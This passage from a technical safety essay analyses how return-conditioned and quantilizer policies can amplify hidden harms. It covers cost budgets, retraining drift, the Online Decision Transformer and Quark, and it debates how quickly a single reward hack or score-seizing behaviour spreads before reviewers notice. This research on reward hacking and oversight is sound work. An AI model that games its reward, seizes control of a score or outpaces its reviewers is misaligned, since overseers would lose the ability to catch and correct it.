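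The closest published method is in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), which also caps a policy at a multiple of a safe policy's probabilities, but then rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. Rescaling can undo the cap, so the final ratio can exceed that multiple. For example, if the policy takes the shortcut on every shift, capping leaves a probability of only 2%, and rescaling turns this back into 100%.

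Their guarantee comes from calibration. They measure the harm of some of the safe policy's actions, reweight those actions to estimate the harm at each multiple, and raise the multiple from a small value until a cautious estimate exceeds the harm the user will accept. The expected harm is then at most the user's limit plus a term that depends on how much the chosen multiple changes when one data point changes. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became invalid. With moderate control, which still allowed over 60% to be invalid, it did slightly better than the uncontrolled model because it wasted fewer attempts.

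This calibration needs examples of the harm, so it can't cover a harm that nobody has recorded. The cap at m/p needs no such examples, but both methods need probabilities. Amin and colleagues note that flow-matching models don't readily supply them, so the cap is hardest to apply to the robot policies where guidance is most common. The cap also doesn't work for a network that outputs only an average, since m would then be a mixture of averages. And p has to be the share of successes in the current situation, and that share can be tiny. A designer can replace 1/p with a fixed number such as 20, which also gives a limit for targets beyond the data.

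The cap doesn't correct errors in m. In the earlier example, where training error doubled the average shortcut rate to 0.1975%, a capped policy could take the shortcut on up to 4.1% of shifts, 41 times the operators' rate. In situations the log doesn't cover, m is a guess. The cap also applies to one decision at a time, so its limit compounds over an episode unless the system applies the cap once to a complete plan.

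## Safety of the demonstrations and of retraining data

The 1/p bound limits how far conditioning can raise hidden cost above the base cost, which depends on how the demonstrators behaved. If developers retrain the policy on its own episodes, those episodes become demonstrations too, and the base cost can rise from round to round.

### A budget for hidden cost

Suppose a designer can accept an expected hidden cost of at most B per episode. The bound then requires base cost/p to be no more than B, so

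p ≥ base cost / B.

In the warehouse, the base cost is 1 unit per shift. The 100-parcel target, which 5% of shifts reach, needs a budget of 20 units. With a budget of 5 units, the designer has to lower the target to a number that at least 20% of shifts reach.

Halving the base cost tightens the limit as much as doubling p, and it can reduce performance much less. If a reviewer finds and deletes all 100 shortcut shifts, 4,900 of the remaining 99,900 shifts reach the target. The success rate of a policy conditioned on the target then falls from 34.5% to 33.2%, and its hidden cost falls from 20 units to zero. Deleting shifts this way only works for harms that a reviewer can recognise.

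The method also needs people who can do the task safely. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks thinks people can demonstrate a safe baseline, though perhaps not a competent one, for tasks such as tending a kitchen or running a company, but he is less sure about managing a smart power grid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback only requires people to judge the results.

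### Harms that nobody has seen

If a harm happens with probability r per shift, the chance that N independent shifts all pass without it is (1 − r)^N, or roughly e^(−rN). This drops below 5% once r exceeds about 3/N. So a log of 100,000 shifts without a collision shows, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below 0.003%. Conditioning can multiply that rate by 1/p, so the limit for the conditioned policy is

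3/(N·p) = 3/5,000 = 0.06%.

N·p is the number of successful shifts in the log, so adding failed shifts doesn't tighten the limit. If a collision costs 100,000 units, a collision rate of 0.06% adds 60 units per shift, three times what the shortcut adds, even though the log contains no collisions.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a collision. If reviewers can check only 5,000 shifts, they learn more from successful shifts than from random ones. Finding no harm in 5,000 random shifts bounds the conditioned policy's harm rate at 1.2%, while finding none in the 5,000 successful shifts bounds it at 0.06%. Reviewers also need to look for risky ways of working, not only accidents. An operator who knocks over a rack usually misses the target, so the accident appears among the failed shifts. The fast driving that caused it also appears among the successful shifts, and the policy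 learns it from them.

### Conditioning on low cost as well

Once reviewers have recorded a cost for each episode, a designer can use that cost as a second condition instead of deleting the bad episodes. The constrained Decision Transformer, which Wachi and colleagues tested, works this way. In the warehouse, the condition becomes "at least 100 parcels and no recorded cost", and a policy that meets it exactly never takes the shortcut. This condition has p = 4.9%, so any harm the reviewers did not record can become up to 20.4 times as likely, instead of 20 times.

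The loss is larger when safety and success conflict. If 4,500 of the 5,000 successful shifts had used the shortcut, the cost condition would reduce p from 5% to 0.5% and raise the limit on all unrecorded harms from 20 to 200. If only shortcut shifts reach 110 parcels, no shift meets both "110 parcels" and "no cost", so the request is outside the data.

Keeping the unsafe episodes lets the model learn from whatever else they contain, and lets users change the allowed cost after training. It also leaves the unsafe behaviour in the network, and a user can bring it out by setting a high allowed cost.

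Errors in the cost record matter because conditioning selects for them. Suppose 10 of the 100 shortcuts happened out of the cameras' view and so are logged with a cost of zero. Then 4,910 shifts meet both conditions, and the policy takes the shortcut on 0.2% of shifts, which is a tenth of the rate without the cost condition but still twice the operators' rate. The usual review would miss these shortcuts because they all happen out of the cameras' view.

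Conditioning on low cost can also retain risky actions that ended well by luck. If a manoeuvre causes an accident one time in ten and the log records only accidents, 90% of the episodes with the manoeuvre count as safe, and conditioning barely reduces the policy's probability of choosing it. A label that records the manoeuvre itself, whether or not it caused an accident, avoids this.

### Carey's three tasks

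Carey's quantilizer experiments show how much the result depends on the demonstrations.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Explicit reward | Aim | What reinforcement learning did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move ahead | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without the bumper trick | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

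Carey played the Mountain Car games himself. For Hopper, he produced 1,462 episodes and a student volunteer produced 2,273, in about four hours. These counts add up to 100 fewer than the paper's total. The pinball games came from a public dataset of people playing Atari. Carey trained one network per quantilizer and compared these networks with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent trained on the explicit reward. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although the paper's text gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

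On Mountain Car and Hopper, the explicit reward rose as q fell, as the theory predicts, but Video Pinball showed no clear trend. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines holds on all three tasks only for the reinforcement learning baseline. Only the strictest Hopper quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation.

The gain probably came from the skill of the top demonstrators. People who lean forward more when playing Hopper tend to walk better, so the 38 or so episodes with the most lean came from better walkers. Carey expected the gain for this reason. Filtering for high explicit reward helps less when the demonstrators who earned it were not better at the real task.

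The 1/q guarantee did not strictly apply to the Hopper networks either, because the trained policy could apply forces that no player had used. The players could only push each joint forwards, backwards or not at all, but the policy applied the average of its predicted pushes.

### Does the filter matter more than the data?

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer built on a generative model becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful. His trusted distribution is a language model prompted to describe how a good person would do a task. One sample is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the distribution.

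Asking a model to answer as an extremely capable good person improves its answers, but also makes it more likely to play, for example, a biologist whose useful invention makes engineered pandemics easier. If we also take the best of many samples, the model might play a biologist more capable than any alive today, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Jermyn also thinks the method adds too little ability for the risk. A 1% quantilizer applies only about 6.6 bits of selection but raises the limit on harm a hundredfold, and training a bigger model for longer would probably add more ability.

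A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, but not safer than the generative model itself. They are for cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The commenter expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter much less than the risk that the training distribution was never safe.

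The two factors multiply in the bound, but the commenter is probably right about which is more uncertain. A designer chooses p, usually within a range of one or two powers of ten, whereas the frequency of convincing villains in a language model's training text is not chosen, and estimates of it could easily differ by a factor of 1,000. Jermyn is right that stricter selection from a fixed distribution increases the danger whenever the harm helps the score. Changing the distribution can avoid that trade-off. For example, deleting the shortcut shifts removed all the known harm and lowered success by about one percentage point.

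Marks, commenting on the same post, proposed another change, which was to keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist while letting the model's standard for such work rise as it trains on its own results. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for a superhuman model, but not very comforting, because there could be a continuous path from a median human to a very dangerous model.

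### Retraining on the policy's own output

Marks calls the general method online generative modeling. His reason for it is that a model which imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. The version he prefers works as follows:

1. Train a return-conditioned policy on human episodes.
2. Set the target at a high percentile of past returns, such as the 95th, and let the policy act in the real environment.
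3. Add the new episodes to the data, with the returns they earned, and train again.
4. Recompute the percentile from the new data and repeat.

Retraining needs the real environment. Korbak, who also worked on the quality markers for language models, pointed out in a comment on the post that a model retrained only on episodes it had imagined should not change on average, because its samples already follow its own distribution and the gradient updates cancel. Change comes from real rewards and from selecting on them.

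Each round of exact conditioning makes an action at most 1/p times as likely as it was in that round's data. If the policy's output replaces the data each time, the limits multiply, so after k rounds an action can be up to (1/p)^k times as likely as it was among the demonstrators. With p = 5%, the limit after three rounds is 8,000. A budget of 5 units allows p to be as low as 20% for a single round, but with three rounds p must be at least about 58% in each.

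To slow the drift, Marks suggests drawing a fixed proportion of the data, such as 50%, from the original human episodes. The table shows how often the policy takes the shortcut when this is tested in the warehouse, assuming that shortcut shifts always have the highest returns.

| Training data | Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output only | Top 5% | 2% | 40% | 100% |
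| Half original | Top 5% | 2% | 21% | 100% |
| 98% original | Top 5% | 2% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Half original | Top 20% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Own output only | At least 100 parcels | 2% | 5.8% | 13.3% |

When half the retraining data is original, the shortcut's share of the data rises from 0.1% to 1.05%, then 10.6%, then 50% over three rounds. Once that share exceeds 5%, the top 5% contains only shortcut shifts, and the original half no longer influences the policy at that target.

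The growth follows a simple rule. Let m be the original share of the data and d the fraction of harmful new episodes that reviewers catch and delete. While the harm is rare, its share of the data is multiplied each round by about

(1 − m)(1 − d)/p,

apart from a small constant contribution from the original data. The share keeps growing unless this factor is below 1. Without reviewers, m has to exceed 1 − p, which is 95% here, and so little new data leaves the policy close to where it was after the first round. With half the data original, reviewers must catch more than 90% of the harmful episodes at p = 5%, or more than 60% at p = 20%.

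Reviewers can spot the shortcut most easily just after the first round. The operators took it once in 1,000 shifts, so a reviewer would have to watch about 3,000 of their shifts for a 95% chance of seeing it. The first conditioned policy takes it on 2% of shifts, so 150 shifts are enough for the same chance.

In the last row of the table, the target stays at 100 parcels instead of moving up with the data. The policy's success rate rises from round to round, so the condition becomes less selective and the drift slows. After k rounds the policy has reweighted the operators' behaviour k times by P(E|a), exactly as guidance with weight k does, so the 5.8% and 13.3% match the figures for guidance weights of 2 and 3. A moving percentile, by contrast, is just as selective in every round.

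The trained network's errors also compound. A behaviour that no demonstrator showed, but that the network produces once in a million episodes, could reach 16% of episodes after four rounds at p = 5% if it scores well and each round is large enough to include it. The base cost doesn't include such behaviour, so the budget calculation can't allow for it.

### The Online Decision Transformer

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, built a system of this general type, but several of its choices differ from Marks's quantilizer. After ordinary training on a log, they fill a buffer with the highest-return episodes in the log. The system then repeats a cycle:

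- The policy plays one complete episode, with a target of twice the expert's return.
- The new episode replaces the oldest one in the buffer.
- The trainer labels the episode with the return it actually earned, not the one requested.
- The network trains on the buffer for 300 updates.

The network outputs a Gaussian distribution instead of a single averaged action, and a constraint holds the distribution's randomness above a minimum so that the policy keeps exploring. When Zheng and colleagues left out the relabelling, performance soon stalled at a poor level.

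On eight simulated-robot logs, 200,000 steps of online experience raised the total score by 49.7 points, compared with 5.6 for a leading method based on value estimates. The final totals were nearly equal, at 605.0 and 597.7, because the value-based method had started higher. More than half of the 49.7-point gain came from one Hopper log, where the score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. Scores on the two HalfCheetah logs hardly changed.

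Selecting the starting buffer by return can greatly increase the share of episodes with hidden cost, even before the policy acts. A buffer of 1,000 episodes from the warehouse log would contain the top 1% of shifts by return. If the 100 shortcut shifts had the highest returns, they would all be included and make up 10% of the buffer, 100 times their share of the log.

Dropping the oldest episodes also removes all the original data, human or otherwise, after enough rounds. The published experiments probably stopped well short of this on most tasks, because the buffer holds up to 1,000 episodes on these robots and 200,000 steps make only 200 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

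The target, twice the expert's return, is the largest departure from a quantilizer. It is outside the data, so p is zero and there is no 1/p limit. Zheng and colleagues also tried a target that followed a percentile of the returns in the buffer, which is close to Marks's proposal. That target is easier to bound, but in this test it did worse than the fixed high target. Higher percentiles did better than lower ones.

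Online training also made the target less effective at controlling the policy's return. On one Hopper log, the return followed the target up to about 0.85 on the paper's scale before online training, and levelled off beyond that. Afterwards it levelled off at a target of about 0.1, so the policy earned nearly the same return for almost any target. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network may have concentrated on a single policy. A designer who noticed a problem then could no longer make the policy milder by lowering the target.

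### Quark

A similar loop works for language models. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues) used it to remove unwanted properties, such as toxicity, from GPT-2. The method starts with a pool of texts that the model wrote in response to prompts, scores each text with a reward function, and then repeats three steps. First, it sorts the pool by reward into equal groups (quantiles), each with its own marker. Second, it trains the model to produce each text from its prompt and its group's marker, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Third, it uses the best group's marker to generate new texts and adds them to the pool.

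Quark used five quantiles for toxicity, so p is 20% and exact conditioning makes no text more than 5 times as likely as it is in the pool. Quark never discards old texts, which slows the compounding considerably. Suppose a flaw appears in 0.1% of the original texts and always earns the top reward, and each round adds as many texts as the original pool held. The flaw's rate in new texts would then be 0.5%, 1.5%, 3.5% and 7% over four rounds. If each round instead replaced the pool, the rates would be 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5%.

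The reward was a score from Google's Perspective API, a service that rates how toxic a text is. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic fell from 52.0% for GPT-2 to 3.5% for Quark and 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Human raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark's text was nearly as fluent as GPT-2's.

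Lu and colleagues also found that using more quantiles, which means a smaller p, lowered toxicity further but, as expected, made the language slightly worse. Training only on the best quantile cut toxicity to 1.4%, but the share of distinct word pairs in the text dropped from 0.79 to 0.43, a side effect of strong selection that the reward did not measure.

Quark trained against toxicity, so these results give no information about harms the reward leaves out. The penalty does little to control those harms because, like the training loss, it hardly depends on how rare the favoured words used to be. Raising a word's probability from one in a million to 1% adds about 0.01 nats to the penalty, although the word becomes 10,000 times as likely. The paper warns that Quark inherits the biases of its reward function.

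Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, developers can delete the markers of the bad quantiles before they release the model, so that users can't ask for those quantiles directly.

### One reward hack among 10,000 episodes

Marks expects a new behaviour to spread slowly. If the policy happens to find a way to cheat for a very high reward, the cheat will still be unusual for the model at first, and people may have time to notice and penalise it. One commenter disagreed, and a long exchange followed about whether a single discovery is enough to change the policy at once.

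The commenter compared the agent to a mouse that has learned a model of a maze. Such a mouse can find the reward in a new place once and go straight there afterwards. The commenter argued that large networks seem to plan implicitly, so they should also need only one example. Suppose returns have followed a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and one episode then earns 10,000. The agent should conclude that the bell curve was wrong and that the true 95th percentile is probably much closer to 10,000, so its behaviour would flip immediately.

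The commenter also worried about conditioning a quantilizer on a particular score. A strategy that seizes complete control of the score could produce exactly that number every time, whereas honest play would often miss it, so the conditioning would favour seizing control.

Marks answered with the example of a policy that trains on its last 10,000 episodes and aims for the top 5%, or 500 episodes, one of which is the cheat. A policy that always cheated at this target would mispredict the other 499, and training would correct it. He argued that the commenter was imagining a system that optimizes for the requested reward, while this one imitates past episodes that earned it. The system also computes the target from the stored episodes, not from the network's estimate of the return distribution.

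For exact conditioning on a percentile, Marks is right about the first step. One episode in 10,000 hardly moves the 95th percentile, which stays near 125, and the policy cheats 0.2% of the time. But the cheating rate can still grow quickly. If each round replaces all 10,000 episodes, it goes from 0.2% to 4%, then 80%. If new episodes replace old ones one at a time and the network learns fast enough to track the changing data, the number of cheats in memory grows by a factor of about e every 500 episodes. The policy would reach a cheating rate of 10% after about 2,000 episodes on average, and would cheat every time roughly 1,150 episodes later. Reviewers would have about 50 examples to find by the time the rate is 10%, so they would get the warning Marks hopes for, but little time to act on it.

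The commenter's prediction applies to a policy conditioned on a numerical return well above what honest play achieves. No ordinary episode then has a return close to the target, and the cheating episode may be the network's only example near it. The Online Decision Transformer sets such a target, twice the expert's return, so Marks's argument about the other 499 episodes doesn't show that the published algorithm is safe.

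The worry about seizing control of the score is also partly justified. A behaviour that always hits the target gets the full 1/p boost each round, however harmful it is. This can happen only after the policy has produced the behaviour, by accident or through the network's errors.

Marks proposed experiments to measure how quickly such behaviour spreads. One uses a small grid world where the agent should water tomatoes but can put a bucket on its head instead, starting from human demonstrations in which this never happens. Another uses Qbert, where a known bug gives unlimited points, to see when the agent finds the bug and how abruptly it switches to exploiting it. A third repeats an experiment that optimised text summaries against a fixed reward model, where strong optimisation had produced summaries that people disliked. Another commenter suggested planting exploits in NetHack, a game where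 AI systems were still far from the best possible play, and counting how often a model first trained on human games found and used them.
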